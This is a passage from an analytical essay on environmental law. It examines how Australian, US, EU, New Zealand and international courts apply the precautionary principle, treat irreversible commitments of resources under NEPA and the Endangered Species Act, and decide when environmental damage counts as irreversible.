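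If both conditions hold, the burden of proof shifts to the developer. The decision-maker must assume that the threat is real unless the developer shows that it does not exist or is negligible. The shift applies only to the question of environmental damage. The decision-maker then weighs that damage against the other considerations, so a developer who cannot disprove the threat may still get permission.

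Any precaution must also be proportionate. Preston tied the degree of precaution to how serious and how uncertain the threat is, and did not think the principle should be used to avoid every risk. One option is adaptive management, which lets a project start and adjusts it as monitoring results come in. The proportionality step is awkward because a decision-maker who has just assumed that the threat is real must then consider how uncertain it is.

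Telstra's experts and an expert appointed by the court concluded that the energy from the antennas "would not conceivably cause any adverse biological health effect", while the council relied mainly on residents without relevant expertise. The emissions also met the public-health standard, according to a case summary from the UN's environment agency, UNEP (2006). Preston found no evidence of a threat of serious or irreversible damage, so the precautionary principle did not apply and Telstra did not have to prove that the antennas were safe. He granted permission subject to conditions.

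The shift in the burden of proof is therefore smaller than it sounds, because objectors must first produce some scientific evidence of a threat. Schuijers thinks the word "shift" is misleading even after they have done so. Uncertainty is a condition for applying the principle, so a developer can hardly be expected to prove that there is no risk, and she finds that courts do not usually require this. She prefers to say that the principle lowers the standard of proof for whoever alleges the threat, and that the decision-maker must then respond with precaution. Her account fits the cases better than Preston's. The two accounts lead to almost the same result when a developer has no evidence at all, because Schuijers thinks such a developer should probably act as if the harm were certain.

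### How much evidence of a threat?

The same court had accepted much weaker evidence in *Leatch v National Parks and Wildlife Service* (1993). A council needed a licence to harm endangered animals along the route of a planned road. The project could harm one of these species, the giant burrowing frog, and scientists knew very little about it. That was enough for Justice Stein to refuse the licence. Estcourt quotes Stein's view that decision-makers "should be cautious" in the face of "uncertainty or ignorance" about environmental harm. The residents of Cheltenham also considered a proposal dangerous, but scientists had studied this kind of energy and did not expect it to hurt them.

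*Duddridge* (1995), an English case with facts similar to *Telstra*, raised the different question of whether a minister was legally obliged to apply the precautionary principle. Families in north-east London feared that magnetic fields from a new underground power cable would increase their children's risk of leukaemia, and they wanted the responsible minister to set limits. The court held that neither European law nor the government's own environmental policy obliged him to apply the principle, and that he could rely on scientific advice that the link was unproven.

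By contrast, the European Union's *Pfizer* judgment (2002) was about whether legislators were allowed to take a precaution. The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make livestock grow faster, because resistant bacteria might spread from animals to people. Pfizer, the manufacturer, pointed out that the EU's own scientific committee had not found an immediate risk to public health. The court upheld the ban, holding that legislators may not act on a purely hypothetical risk but do not need conclusive proof if the available scientific data adequately support the risk. Preston used almost the same formula in *Telstra*.

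*Duddridge* and *Pfizer* suggest that courts will permit a precaution much more readily than they will compel one. Pfizer challenged a regulator that had chosen to act, while the London families tried to force one to act. A statute or code can narrow this gap by making the precautionary principle a duty.

A code of practice made "serious or irreversible damage" the trigger for precaution by VicForests, the state agency that sold timber from public forests in Victoria. Friends of Leadbeater's Possum, an environmental group, sued over logging in 66 areas of forest that were home to two threatened species, the Leadbeater's possum and the greater glider. According to the Federal Court of Australia's summary of *Friends of Leadbeater's Possum Inc v VicForests (No 4)* (2020), the group's argument about precaution focused on "serious" damage to the glider. If the code had said "and" instead of "or",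 the group would also have had to prove that the damage was irreversible.

Justice Mortimer had far more evidence than Stein had in *Leatch*. Official conservation documents recognised the threat from logging, two experts testified that the forest was critical habitat, and people had detected one or both species in or around all 66 areas. Much was still unknown about how gliders cope with nearby logging, but Mortimer ruled that VicForests could not "do nothing or procrastinate" until it had better data. She found that it relied on flawed habitat maps, had not considered developing its own comprehensive surveys before logging, and seldom changed its plans when someone found a glider. She also found that its policy for protecting gliders was mainly a defensive document that VicForests was reluctant to carry out.

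VicForests won the appeal in 2021 on a different point. The Federal Court of Australia held that the federal environment statute under which the group had sued did not apply to logging in regions covered by a federal-state forestry agreement, even if the logger had broken the code. The court also rejected all of VicForests' arguments about the precautionary principle, but noted that it was considering them only "in a summary manner" because the exemption had already decided the appeal. The endorsement of Mortimer's approach is therefore less authoritative than it first appears, and it seems to have had little effect on the agency. The legal publisher LexisNexis (2024) reports that, in a later case, another court found VicForests' approach "strikingly similar" about two years on.

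### Is the threshold too vague?

VicForests had argued that the precautionary principle was too vague to enforce, since it does not dictate a particular result and, under Mortimer's reading of the law, a breach could expose a logger to criminal penalties. The appeal judges replied that a rule can be hard to apply without being impossible, and that courts regularly apply broad standards, such as whether a driver took "reasonable care".

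The comparison is fair, but judges have a very large body of cases on reasonable care and only a few on precaution. They also disagree about how much uncertainty is required. Preston's test requires "considerable" uncertainty, while Justice Osborn required "substantial" uncertainty in a 2010 logging case, and other judges have set no standard. Victoria dealt with this by amending its logging code to adopt Osborn's interpretation, which is a sensible way to make the principle more predictable.

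In a 2022 case about the tree geebung, an endangered tree that grows only in one region of Victoria, the precautionary principle led to precise logging rules. Justice Garde found that logging and fire threatened the species and that the losses could take centuries to reverse. Nobody knew exactly how many of the trees there were or where they grew. After hearing from experts, he ordered VicForests to survey wet forest along lines 30 metres apart, protect mature trees with a buffer of at least 50 metres in radius, and add a 10-metre firebreak. VicForests could depart from these rules only if they were not reasonably practicable, and it then had to record every tree it damaged and explain why.

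Schuijers hopes that such rulings will gradually create a precautionary standard that developers can follow. This is plausible for logging, where the same questions recur and surveys give fairly clear answers. A standard will be harder to develop for new technologies, which may not resemble any earlier case. Until such a standard exists, a developer may learn what the principle requires only after losing in court.

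### Precautions with their own risks

Like Sunstein's version of the principle, Principle 15 gives little guidance when both choices threaten the environment. An example is the May 2026 Australian ruling in *Friends of Nyah Vinifera Park Inc v Minister for Environment and Water*, in which Horan (2026) considered a plan to flood part of a forest on the Murray River. Building the necessary banks and water gates would destroy habitat critical to the survival of the regent parrot, a threatened species. But the forest was short of water. The developer reported that, because the river is regulated, flows of a size that would naturally last about five months now lasted only five weeks.

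A government official approved the plan because the extra water would probably improve the parrot's breeding habitat elsewhere on the floodplain. The environmental group challenging the approval argued that these benefits were highly uncertain and that flooding at the wrong time, or for too long, could damage the habitat further. It claimed that the official had not properly considered the precautionary principle. Justice Horan found no legal error in the approval and dismissed the case.

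The group had a reasonable point because the loss of habitat was much more certain than the benefits. But refusing permission could have left the forest to decline, so the official could not have used "err on the side of caution" to decide. The definition of the principle that Australian governments agreed on in 1992 is more useful here than Principle 15 because it also calls for "an assessment of the risk-weighted consequences of various options". An official following it would have to compare the risks of building with the risks of leaving the forest as it was.

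Preston answered this kind of objection by appealing to proportionality. He accepted that decision-makers may have to weigh precautions against other needs, including food, water, health and shelter. Estcourt quotes a similar statement from an earlier Western Australian judgment, that the principle "does dictate caution, but it does not dictate inaction". These replies work, but they also weaken the principle. If officials must compare all the risks anyway, the principle's main effect is to stop them from ignoring a risk because the evidence is incomplete.

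### Deference to ministers

Preston could apply the principle himself because he was remaking the council's decision. In most challenges to a minister's decision, the judge may check only whether it was lawful. In a 2009 case about a Tasmanian pulp mill, the Federal Court held that the federal environment minister had to take account of the precautionary principle but could decide how much weight to give it. This leaves the choice with an elected politician, who can also consider jobs and costs, but a minister could mention the principle and then ignore it.

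A 2022 ruling on the Tasmanian masked owl concerned works that the mining company MMG wanted to carry out for a waste storage facility in the Tarkine rainforest. An official decided that the works did not need a full federal assessment if MMG followed certain conditions, none of which specifically protected the owl. Her only statement on precaution, quoted in Kellehers Australia's *The precautionary principle in EPBC Act referrals* (2022), was one sentence saying that she "took account of the precautionary principle". Moshinsky (2022), in *Bob Brown Foundation Inc v Minister for the Environment (No 2)*, held that this was not enough. An official had to bring "an active intellectual process" to the question of whether there was a threat of serious or irreversible damage, and had to reach a finding. The foundation therefore won without having to prove that the works would harm the owl.

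Schuijers goes further, arguing that once both of Preston's conditions hold, a minister must take some precaution, however strong the economic case against it. The minister can choose which precaution to take, but a minister who takes none has not, in her view, really taken the principle into account.

The Federal Court of Australia reached the opposite result in *Friends of the Gelorup Corridor Inc v Minister for the Environment* (2023), a case about a ring road in Western Australia that would affect several protected species. The official had applied the precautionary principle to only one of them, and a local group argued that this was unlawful. All three appeal judges rejected the challenge, but Maddocks reports that they disagreed about the principle. Two of them read the word "postponing" literally and reasoned that approving or refusing a road does not postpone a measure to protect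 the environment, so the principle does not directly apply to the decision. In their view, an official only has to be aware of the principle and reason consistently with it, and does not need to test Preston's conditions for each species.

This reading follows the double negative closely, but it gives the principle very little effect. The statute specifically lists approvals among the decisions for which the minister must consider precaution, which would be odd if the principle did not apply directly to them. The third judge, Justice Feutrill, reasoned more simply that refusing permission can itself be a measure to prevent environmental damage, but that the principle does not always require a refusal.

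*Gelorup* is hard to reconcile with the masked owl ruling, and it carries more authority because three appeal judges decided it, while a single judge decided the owl case. A court could still distinguish the cases, because the official in *Gelorup* had at least applied the principle to one species, while the official in the owl case wrote only a single sentence. But if later courts follow the *Gelorup* majority, a group challenging a federal approval probably won't succeed just by showing that the official skipped Preston's test for a particular species.

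## Irreversible commitments of resources in environmental and species law

Australian officials who apply the precautionary principle have to predict how serious or permanent future damage will be. Two US statutes partly avoid the need for that prediction by focusing on actions the government is about to take, such as signing a lease or building a dam. Both use almost the same phrase, "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources". The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a federal agency to disclose these commitments in its environmental impact statement, but then allows the agency to make them. Section 7(d) of the Endangered Species Act prohibits an agency from making some of them while it is consulting wildlife experts about a protected species.

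### What an impact statement has to disclose

An environmental impact statement covers a project's effects, its unavoidable harm and the alternatives. It must also list the project's irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources. The Interior Department wrote such a statement before it sold oil leases in the Beaufort Sea, north of Alaska, in 1979. Judge Aubrey Robinson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted from the statement in *North Slope Borough v. Andrus* (1980).

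The department expected the oil industry to drive away animals the local Inupiat people hunt. It thought this might be irreversible, because gulls, ravens and sick foxes usually move into the places other animals leave. It called early deaths from declining health "definitely irretrievable", and said the same of Inupiat customs if the decline lasted until nobody remembered them. This is a much broader idea of "resources" than oil or land.

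The department then held the sale. Robinson wrote that NEPA allows a decision that is certain to cause serious environmental damage, as long as the decision is not arbitrary. Courts also use the idea of an irreversible commitment to decide when the statement is due, because its disclosures are useless once officials can no longer change their minds. The agency must finish the statement before the commitment point, after which it can no longer stop or change the project.

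### Leases and the power to refuse

The point at which an oil project irreversibly commits resources is hard to identify because the government approves the project in stages. It sells a lease first and approves individual wells later, and signing a lease does not disturb any land. But the lease gives the company a right to use "so much of the leased lands as is necessary" to reach the oil, according to *Wilderness Society v. Haaland*, a 2024 court ruling published by Counsel Stack.

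The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Peterson* (1983). The government had issued leases in the Palisades, a 247,000-acre roadless area that the Forest Service was still considering for wilderness protection. Most of the land was under leases that barred companies from using the surface without further approval, but on the other 28,000 acres the government could only impose conditions to reduce the damage. It had not written an impact statement for any of the leases.

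The Sierra Club argued, and the court agreed, that issuing the leases on the 28,000 acres was itself the irreversible commitment, because the government could no longer refuse drilling there. According to a study from the National Academies Press, the government could delay the impact statement until after it issued a lease only if it kept complete power to "preclude surface disturbing activities".

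The Ninth Circuit's *Conner v. Burford* (1988) concerned more than 700 oil and gas leases on about 1.3 million acres of national forest in Montana, where grizzly bears and gray wolves live. The Forest Service had prepared shorter environmental assessments and concluded that selling the leases would have no significant impact. The trial judge ruled that it needed a full environmental impact statement for all of them. He included even the leases that barred use of the surface because he worried about "a piecemeal invasion of the forests", in which the government might later approve one well after another without ever studying their combined effect.

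The Ninth Circuit required an environmental impact statement only for the leases that did not bar use of the surface. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, filed when oil companies asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, summarises the reasoning. Under these leases, the government could impose only conditions that were consistent with producing oil, so it could not refuse all drilling and roadbuilding. The judges seriously doubted that conditions alone could make the effects insignificant. About 500 of the leases barred use of the surface on only part of the land, so a single lease could need a statement for just the remaining part.

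*Peterson* and *Conner* let agencies choose between studying the effects now and keeping the power to refuse later. This is a sensible use of option value, because the study can wait as long as the government can still refuse. It also gives agencies an easy way to postpone the work. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, in a similar case about leases at Deep Creek in Montana, describes a rule that the Agriculture Department proposed in January 1989. Under that rule, every new lease in a national forest would have let the government ban all operations, so under *Conner* none would have needed an impact statement before the sale.

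The trial judge's worry applies to this approach too, because a power to refuse may be hard to use after a company has spent years and millions of dollars on a lease. The National Academies Press study recommended that all onshore leases let the government stop further activity if serious environmental harm was likely and the benefits of stopping outweighed the costs. The company would then recover its direct costs. Compensation would treat companies fairly but give officials a financial reason not to use the power.

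### The argument for reviewing one step at a time

The government argued in *Conner* that an impact statement was impracticable at the leasing stage because nobody could yet predict the size, location or timing of any oil production. The Tenth Circuit had accepted a similar argument in *Park County* (1987), finding that the development plans were "not concrete enough at the leasing stage". The Justice Department told the Supreme Court that the two rulings did not clearly conflict, since the Montana forests in *Conner* included large roadless areas and the *Park County* land did not. The Court declined to hear *Conner*.

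The Ninth Circuit answered that an agency that doesn't know enough can sell leases that keep its power to refuse development. This is convincing. The government had a good reason to leave the details for later, but once it gives up that power, a later study can only help it decide matters such as where to put a road.

### A dam, a fish and section 7(d)

Congress wrote section 7(d) in response to *TVA v. Hill* (1978). The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, had nearly finished the Tellico Dam, which would have destroyed the habitat of the snail darter, a small endangered fish. The agency had spent $78 million on the dam and could not recover about $53 million of it. The trial judge refused to stop the project because he thought a project could get so close to completion that nobody could modify it. The Supreme Court stopped the dam because it found that Congress had given endangered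 species "the highest of priorities".

The ruling protected the fish, but it also showed that an agency could spend most of its budget before anyone dealt with the conflict. Later that year, Congress created a committee that could exempt a project from the Endangered Species Act, and it added section 7(d) to stop agencies from spending their way past the problem. The two changes are linked. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*, the committee cannot grant an exemption if the agency or the applicant has made a commitment that section 7(d) prohibits. (The committee refused to exempt the Tellico Dam, but Congress exempted it in a separate law in 1979 and the agency completed it.)

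Section 7 requires every federal agency to ensure that its actions are not likely to jeopardise a protected species or destroy its critical habitat. If a project is likely to harm a species, the agency must formally consult the Fish and Wildlife Service or, for marine species, the National Marine Fisheries Service. The service then writes a biological opinion. If the service finds that the project would violate Section 7, it must suggest any "reasonable and prudent alternatives" it can find, which are changes to the project that would avoid the violation.

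During consultation, section 7(d) of the Endangered Species Act prohibits "any irreversible or irretrievable commitment of resources" that would foreclose a reasonable and prudent alternative. This prohibition binds private permit applicants as well as the agency, whereas NEPA's disclosure duty applies only to the agency.

Many permanent acts are still legal under this rule. Suppose a planned road could pass north or south of a nesting site, and both routes start from the same car park. Paving the car park is permanent but leaves both routes open. Clearing the nesting site's only spare habitat, however, might make the southern route impossible. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Section 7(d) of the Endangered Species Act and Habitat Conservation Plans* follows the same reasoning. It treats the permanent loss of possible alternative habitat as a likely violation, except where the patches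 are too small and isolated to help the species survive and losing them does not harm any protected animals.

### Which acts foreclose an alternative?

In *North Slope*, Robinson applied section 7(d) to the Beaufort Sea leases. Endangered bowhead whales, numbering 2,264 by the best estimate, migrate through the area. The government lacked the information to say whether oil production would jeopardise them. Robinson held that section 7(d) prohibits a large investment if the project is reasonably likely to violate the species rule and the investment is not "salvageable", meaning that nobody could use what it paid for in an alternative or another project.

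The lease sale passed this test. Companies expected to spend about $157 million on early surveys, but Robinson thought the results would be useful for other Arctic projects even if nobody drilled in the Beaufort Sea. However, he ruled that the government had failed to obtain a proper biological opinion. The D.C. Circuit reversed him on that point later in 1980 but agreed about section 7(d). It stressed that the Secretary of the Interior could still reject any plan to explore or drill, and that the companies had accepted the risk of losing their money.

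This follows the wording of section 7(d) closely, because the Secretary had kept his legal power to protect the whales. But the sale attracted bids of more than $1 billion, which would make it politically difficult to refuse every well. There was already some evidence of financial pressure. The fisheries service had recommended a seasonal drilling ban until the government could ensure the whales were safe, but the Secretary limited the ban to two years. The only reason Robinson could find was that an indefinite ban would have made the leases worthless. Environmental Law Reporter (1980) commented that the offshore lease rulings had weakened the "sometimes harsh mandate" of the Endangered Species Act.

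In *Conner*, the government made the same argument for its onshore leases, all of which let it ban any activity likely to jeopardise a protected species. The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument, holding that the biological opinion had to cover every stage, from leasing to the abandonment of the wells, using the best information available. The court distinguished the offshore cases because the offshore drilling statute divides each project into separate stages, with a review at each one, and the onshore statute did not.

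Judge Wallace, dissenting, thought the clause protecting species made leasing as separate a stage onshore as it was offshore. This is a good point about section 7(d), because the test there is whether the government can still refuse, and a contract can preserve that power as well as a statute can. The majority, however, was mainly applying the separate duty to obtain a biological opinion. Keeping the power to refuse can postpone an impact statement under NEPA, but in *Conner* it did not excuse the government from obtaining a full biological opinion.

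In *Pacific Rivers Council v. Thomas* (1994), the Ninth Circuit confirmed that section 7(d) does not give agencies permission to proceed. The government had listed the Snake River chinook salmon as threatened in 1992. The Forest Service checked about 3,500 projects in two Oregon forests and suspended more than 700 that were likely to harm the fish. It let others continue, including logging, roads and grazing, because it considered them unlikely to harm the salmon and therefore not irreversible commitments of resources. But it had never formally consulted the fisheries service about the two forest plans that governed these projects.

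The judges held that section 7(d) applies only after consultation begins. Until then, the Forest Service had to stop every project that might affect the salmon, even if the project was reversible. Once consultation began, a court could decide which projects to allow. The Ninth Circuit had already ruled in *Lane County* (1992), a spotted owl case, that timber sales are always irreversible commitments.

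When the Oregon case returned to the trial judge, he barred timber sales but allowed grazing and the removal of fallen timber, because the Forest Service could change both at any time. He reasoned that cattle "may be moved, fenced, and herded". He also noted that section 7(d) is difficult to apply because a court has to decide whether a project forecloses alternatives before the fisheries service has identified them.

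A federal district judge in neighbouring Idaho declined to follow him in *Pacific Rivers Council v. Thomas* (1996). The Forest Service wanted to let 738 cattle into pastures along salmon streams. It had begun consulting the fisheries service and had decided on its own that grazing two of the three pastures was unlikely to harm the fish, but the fisheries service had not agreed. The judge kept the cattle out until the consultation was finished, without deciding whether grazing was irreversible. He noted that in *North Slope* and a similar case about a sewage tunnel in Massachusetts, the project had gone ahead under the direct oversight of the fisheries service or the Secretary.

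The Oregon judge's reasoning is less convincing for the fish than for the cattle. The Forest Service can move a herd in September, but that will not restore a salmon nest the herd trampled in August. The Idaho ruling avoids this problem by leaving the judgment to the agency that knows about salmon. It also relies heavily on that agency's approval, although the Fish and Wildlife Service notes that neither the statute nor the joint regulations expressly require such approval for a section 7(d) decision.

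| Act during consultation | Ruling under section 7(d) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore lease sale and early surveys (*North Slope*, 1980) | Allowed | The Secretary could still refuse drilling, and the survey data would be useful elsewhere |
| Timber sales (*Lane County*, 1992) | Barred | The sale itself is an irreversible commitment |
| Building a sewage tunnel in Massachusetts (1993) | Allowed | The tunnel could form part of several alternative plans |
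| Grazing and removal of fallen timber in Oregon (on remand from the 1994 ruling) | Allowed | The Forest Service could change both at any time |
| Grazing in Idaho (1996) | Barred until consultation ended | The Forest Service could not decide alone that the grazing was safe |

The manager of the Idaho ranch estimated that he would lose about $225,000 if he had to sell the cattle. In *Winter*, losses on the defendant's side helped defeat the injunction. The Idaho judge did not weigh the rancher's loss this way, because the Ninth Circuit had held that Congress had already settled the balance of hardships in favour of protected species. A plaintiff who relies only on NEPA does not have this advantage.

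### Changes to the rules since 2023

Congress, the White House and the Supreme Court have all cut back NEPA since 2023. In 2023, Congress amended the disclosure duty so that an impact statement has to list only irreversible and irretrievable commitments of "Federal resources". This makes little difference to a lease in a national forest, which is federal land, but it could have greatly changed the Beaufort Sea statement, because Inupiat health and customs are not obviously federal resources. An agency might still have to discuss them as effects of the project, but it could leave them out of the list of permanent losses. The 2023 amendments also generally limit impact statements to 150 pages and give agencies two years to write them.

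The White House's Council on Environmental Quality then repealed the NEPA regulations that had applied across the government since 1978. It issued an interim rule in February 2025 and made the repeal final in January 2026. One of the repealed regulations was similar to section 7(d) and barred any step that would harm the environment or limit the choice of reasonable alternatives until the agency finished its review. Agencies can keep a similar ban in their own procedures, but the protection now depends more on which agency is in charge and on older court rulings such as *Peterson*.

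In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The environmental impact statement ran to more than 3,600 pages, but the D.C. Circuit had found that it did not adequately cover the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. All eight justices who took part disagreed. Writing for the majority, Justice Kavanaugh told courts to give agencies "substantial deference" on how much to study. He added that a flaw in the statement does not by itself justify cancelling the approval, unless more study might have led the agency to reject the project.

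*Seven County* does not overrule *Peterson* or *Conner*. The oil wells and refineries in *Seven County* were separate projects from the railway, and the railway's regulator had no authority over them. By contrast, an oil lease and the well that follows it are parts of one project, and the same government controls both. Still, an agency that wants to postpone a study can now argue that a court should defer to its view of how much it needs to know at each stage.

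There is a reasonable case for faster reviews. The Council on Environmental Quality calculated in 2020 that impact statements took four and a half years on average, and the delays affect solar farms and power lines as well as oil wells. Adding detail to a study that already runs to thousands of pages is unlikely to change many officials' minds.

The argument against is that a hurried study may miss a problem that becomes expensive later. In a passage that Robinson quoted, Senator Culver said of the 1978 species amendments that the earlier an agency recognises a conflict, the easier it is to design an alternative or abandon the project. The Tellico Dam is an example of the trouble that late recognition can cause.

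These arguments are mostly about how long a study should take, while the commitment point is about when the agency has to finish it. Page limits and deadlines are fairly easy to reconcile with *Peterson*, because an agency can write a short statement in a year and still complete it before signing the lease. Repealing the ban on early steps is harder to defend as a way to save time, because an agency could obey that ban without writing a longer statement.

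Section 7(d) has changed less because it is in a statute, which the wildlife agencies cannot repeal. In November 2025 the wildlife agencies proposed restoring much of the 2019 version of their consultation rules, which defines more narrowly the effects an agency must count. Under those rules, agencies may find that fewer projects need consultation, and section 7(d) does not apply until consultation begins.

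## Where courts draw the line between reversible and irreversible

In the cases about leases and timber sales, judges mostly looked for the commitment point. In other cases they have to classify the damage itself, which is often neither clearly permanent nor clearly temporary. A polluted bay may recover in ten years and a felled forest in three hundred. Engineers may be able to refill a drained marsh, but nobody wants to pay what it would cost. Where courts draw the line depends heavily on why they need to classify the damage.

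### How long must the damage last?

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Amoco Production Co. v. Village of Gambell* (1987) concerned oil exploration in the Bering Sea, where the Interior Department had leased areas of seabed to oil companies. Alaska Native villagers who hunted and fished there argued that the department had skipped a procedure that protects their food supply. The Ninth Circuit halted all activity under the leases because it presumed irreparable damage whenever an agency had failed to study a project's effects thoroughly.

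The justices rejected that presumption. Justice White wrote that money can seldom make up for environmental injury, which is "often permanent or at least of long duration". He called both permanent and long-lasting injury irreparable, but did not say how long the injury must last. A plaintiff therefore does not have to show that the damage would last forever. If the injury is likely enough, White wrote, the balance of harms will usually favour an injunction.

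The villagers lost because the injury was improbable, not because it would have been temporary. The trial judge had found that exploration would not significantly restrict hunting and fishing, and that the government could still control the later stages. For one of the two areas, the department put the chance of ever producing oil at 13%. The companies, however, had committed about $70 million to that summer's exploration and could not have recovered it after an injunction. (The villagers would have lost anyway, because the justices also held that the statute did not apply that far offshore.)

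How long damage lasts can also depend on who suffers it. The department accepted that a major oil spill during production might significantly restrict hunting and fishing for a limited time in some places. Even if the seals and fish could return afterwards, a family could not recover a season's hunt it had missed.

The Court of Justice of the European Union required much less proof in *European Commission v Republic of Poland* (2017). The case concerned Białowieża, one of Europe's best-preserved natural forests, which has centuries-old trees and a lot of the dead wood that rare beetles and woodpeckers need. In 2016, as spruce bark beetles spread through the forest, Poland's environment minister approved more logging, and the state forestry office later began removing dead and infested trees from about 34,000 hectares. The European Commission sued and asked the court to stop the logging until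 it had decided the case.

The Commission had to show a risk of damage that was both serious and irreparable. The judges reasoned that the damage would be irreparable because nobody could restore the logged areas to their former state. It would be serious because of the scale and intensity of the logging, which could reach 188,000 cubic metres of wood and turn a large area of natural forest into a harvested one. On this reasoning, felling a single ancient oak would probably be irreparable but not serious.

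The result also depended on how the judges described the forest. They saw it as a set of protected habitats made up of old, dying and dead trees, which seedlings cannot replace. If the law had protected only tree cover, the damage would have been largely reversible within a few decades, because Poland's plan included replanting.

The Court of Justice of the European Union began with the usual rule that the applicant must show a sufficient probability of damage, but then applied the precautionary principle. It found the case urgent because no scientific information ruled out irreversible effects "beyond all reasonable doubt". The Alaskan villagers would have had a much better chance under this standard.

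Poland replied that stopping the logging would cause irreparable damage because the beetles would spread. It valued this damage at about €757 million and wanted the Commission to put up security for that amount. The judges refused to require security because the European Union could afford to pay any damages. They also noted that Poland had not explained why a pause of a few months would destroy any habitat. As in *Cottrell*, it was sensible to compare the harm from logging with the harm from a pause in this way, because only the logging would be permanent.

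The order allowed felling only where nothing else could protect people near roads and other infrastructure. The court also threatened Poland with a penalty of at least €100,000 a day. According to *Winter Is Coming. The Polish Woodworm Games*, Poland had ignored an earlier order and continued logging, citing public security.

### Can monitoring keep a project reversible?

Adaptive management, in which a regulator adjusts a project in response to monitoring, keeps damage reversible only if someone notices it and acts in time.

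*Sustain Our Sounds Incorporated v The New Zealand King Salmon Company Limited* (2014), a Supreme Court of New Zealand case, concerned salmon farms in the Marlborough Sounds, a group of sea inlets. Farmed salmon release nitrogen, which feeds algae. Nitrogen levels in the Sounds were low. The board of inquiry that considered the farms accepted that a shift to nutrient-rich, "eutrophic" water would be "an ecological disaster".

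The company wanted nine farms, and the board approved four, with detailed conditions for monitoring them and dealing with any harm. The company proposed to raise the amount of feed over time, up to a maximum. A local group, Sustain Our Sounds, objected that scientists had modelled the initial feed levels but not the maximum. The group also argued that there was too little information about existing water quality to rely even on that model. The judges dismissed its appeal over three of the farms. They had overturned the approval of the fourth in a separate case.

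New Zealand's coastal policy requires precaution when the effects of an activity are uncertain but "potentially significantly adverse", so they do not have to be irreversible. Irreversibility matters at the next step, when a court considers whether adaptive management is precautionary enough. A summary from New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries lists four things the judges looked for:

- good information about the environment at the start
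- effective monitoring with suitable indicators of harm
- thresholds that require a response before the effects do too much damage
- the ability to put effects right while they are still reversible

The last condition is the most demanding because of delays. Suppose inspectors test the water every three months, the company needs two months to cut the feed, and algae keep growing for another four months on the nitrogen already there. Nine months could then pass between the start of a problem and any improvement. The threshold would have to trigger a response at least nine months before the damage became irreversible, and nobody can set it properly without a rough idea of when that would be. This is why the group's complaint about missing information was serious.

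This approach suits salmon farming fairly well, because the company can reduce the feed and the mussel farms in the Sounds remove some of the nitrogen. It suits logging less well, because a forester who learns of damage through monitoring might spare the next stand of old trees but cannot restore one already cut.

The judges also considered how serious the consequences would be if adaptive management failed. According to the Ministry for Primary Industries, they said even a small remaining risk of wiping out an endangered species might rule out that approach, while a larger risk of less serious harm might not. In *Amoco*, by contrast, the low probability of injury was a main reason for refusing the injunction.

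### Does a price make a loss reparable?

In 2010 Nicaragua dug a channel through a small coastal wetland that both it and Costa Rica claimed. In March 2011 the ICJ ordered both states to keep their personnel out, except that Costa Rica could send in environmental staff if necessary to avoid "irreparable prejudice" to the wetland. Nicaragua breached the order by digging two more channels in 2013. In 2015 the court ruled that the land belonged to Costa Rica and that Nicaragua had to pay compensation.

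In *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2018), the International Court of Justice set the compensation Nicaragua owed Costa Rica because the two governments could not agree on an amount. It was the court's first ruling on a claim for compensation for environmental damage. Costa Rica asked for about $6.7 million, including its expenses but before interest. Nicaragua said it owed no more than $188,504.

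To value the damage, Costa Rica added up the value of the goods and services the wetland had provided, while Nicaragua used the cost of replacing them. ESCR-Net, a human rights network, reports that Costa Rica estimated recovery would take about 50 years and Nicaragua 20 to 30.

The judges did not fully adopt either method. Costa Rica had claimed for six kinds of loss. The judges rejected two, protection against natural hazards and the formation and retention of soil, because Costa Rica had not proved them. They accepted the loss of trees, other raw materials, air-quality services and biodiversity. They made an "overall assessment" of these losses, considering that the area was a protected wetland, that it could partly regenerate by itself, and that removing trees had done the most damage. They awarded one sum for the lost goods and services and another for restoration.

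An overall assessment avoids false precision, but it makes it hard to tell how much the judges thought the biodiversity was worth. They had good reason not to rely on either side's recovery period, because they found that no single period fitted the whole area. Grasses can return long before large trees do, so damage to the same wetland can be reversible in some respects and nearly permanent in others.

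By the time the ICJ set compensation in 2018, the judges could no longer prevent the damage, and awarding nothing would have treated the lost trees and wildlife as worthless. The award settled what Nicaragua owed, but it does not show that the harm was reparable, because Costa Rica could not necessarily buy an equivalent wetland with the money.

The International Court of Justice ordered Nicaragua to pay for the damage it had done and for part of the cost of a dyke that Costa Rica had built across one of the 2013 channels to prevent further damage. The judgment lists the dyke among the costs of "preventing irreparable prejudice to the environment".

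### A forest, a wetland and a subspecies

Courts do not take irreversibility literally. Nobody can change the past, so every act is irreversible in some sense, and a literal test would treat a parking fine and an extinction alike. When Poland argued that the daily penalty would be irreversible, the judges replied that the penalty would not affect their final decision.

Judges consider the scale and duration of the damage, whether anything could replace what is lost, and the cost of restoration. Preston's factors in *Telstra* largely overlap with these. Duration and restoration cost bear on whether the damage is reversible, the availability of substitutes mostly on whether it is reparable, and scale on whether it is serious. The table applies these criteria to three losses.

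| | Felled old forest | Wetland drained by a channel | Extinct island subspecies of bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | From a few trees to thousands of hectares | Often local, though wildlife elsewhere may depend on it | Possibly a few hundred birds |
| Duration | Centuries | Often decades, if the water returns | Permanent |
| Substitutes | Other timber, but few other old forests | Other wetlands for some services | Perhaps a related subspecies from the mainland |
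| Cost of restoration | Replanting is cheap, but no payment makes trees old | Blocking the channel may be affordable | No known method at any price |

For a large old forest, the criteria mostly give the same result. The low cost of replanting could mislead a judge, because that money buys only a young forest. The loss of a small patch of old forest is harder to classify, since it lasts just as long but affects much less.

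The drained wetland looks the most reversible, but this depends on its surroundings. If other drainage has already removed the plants and animals that would recolonise it, blocking the channel may produce only a pond. Schuijers argues that precautionary decisions should take account of how degraded the environment already is. Her example is the tree geebung, which can regrow only from seed and is vulnerable to changes in fire patterns as the climate warms. A species might recover from logging in a stable climate but not in one with more frequent fires.

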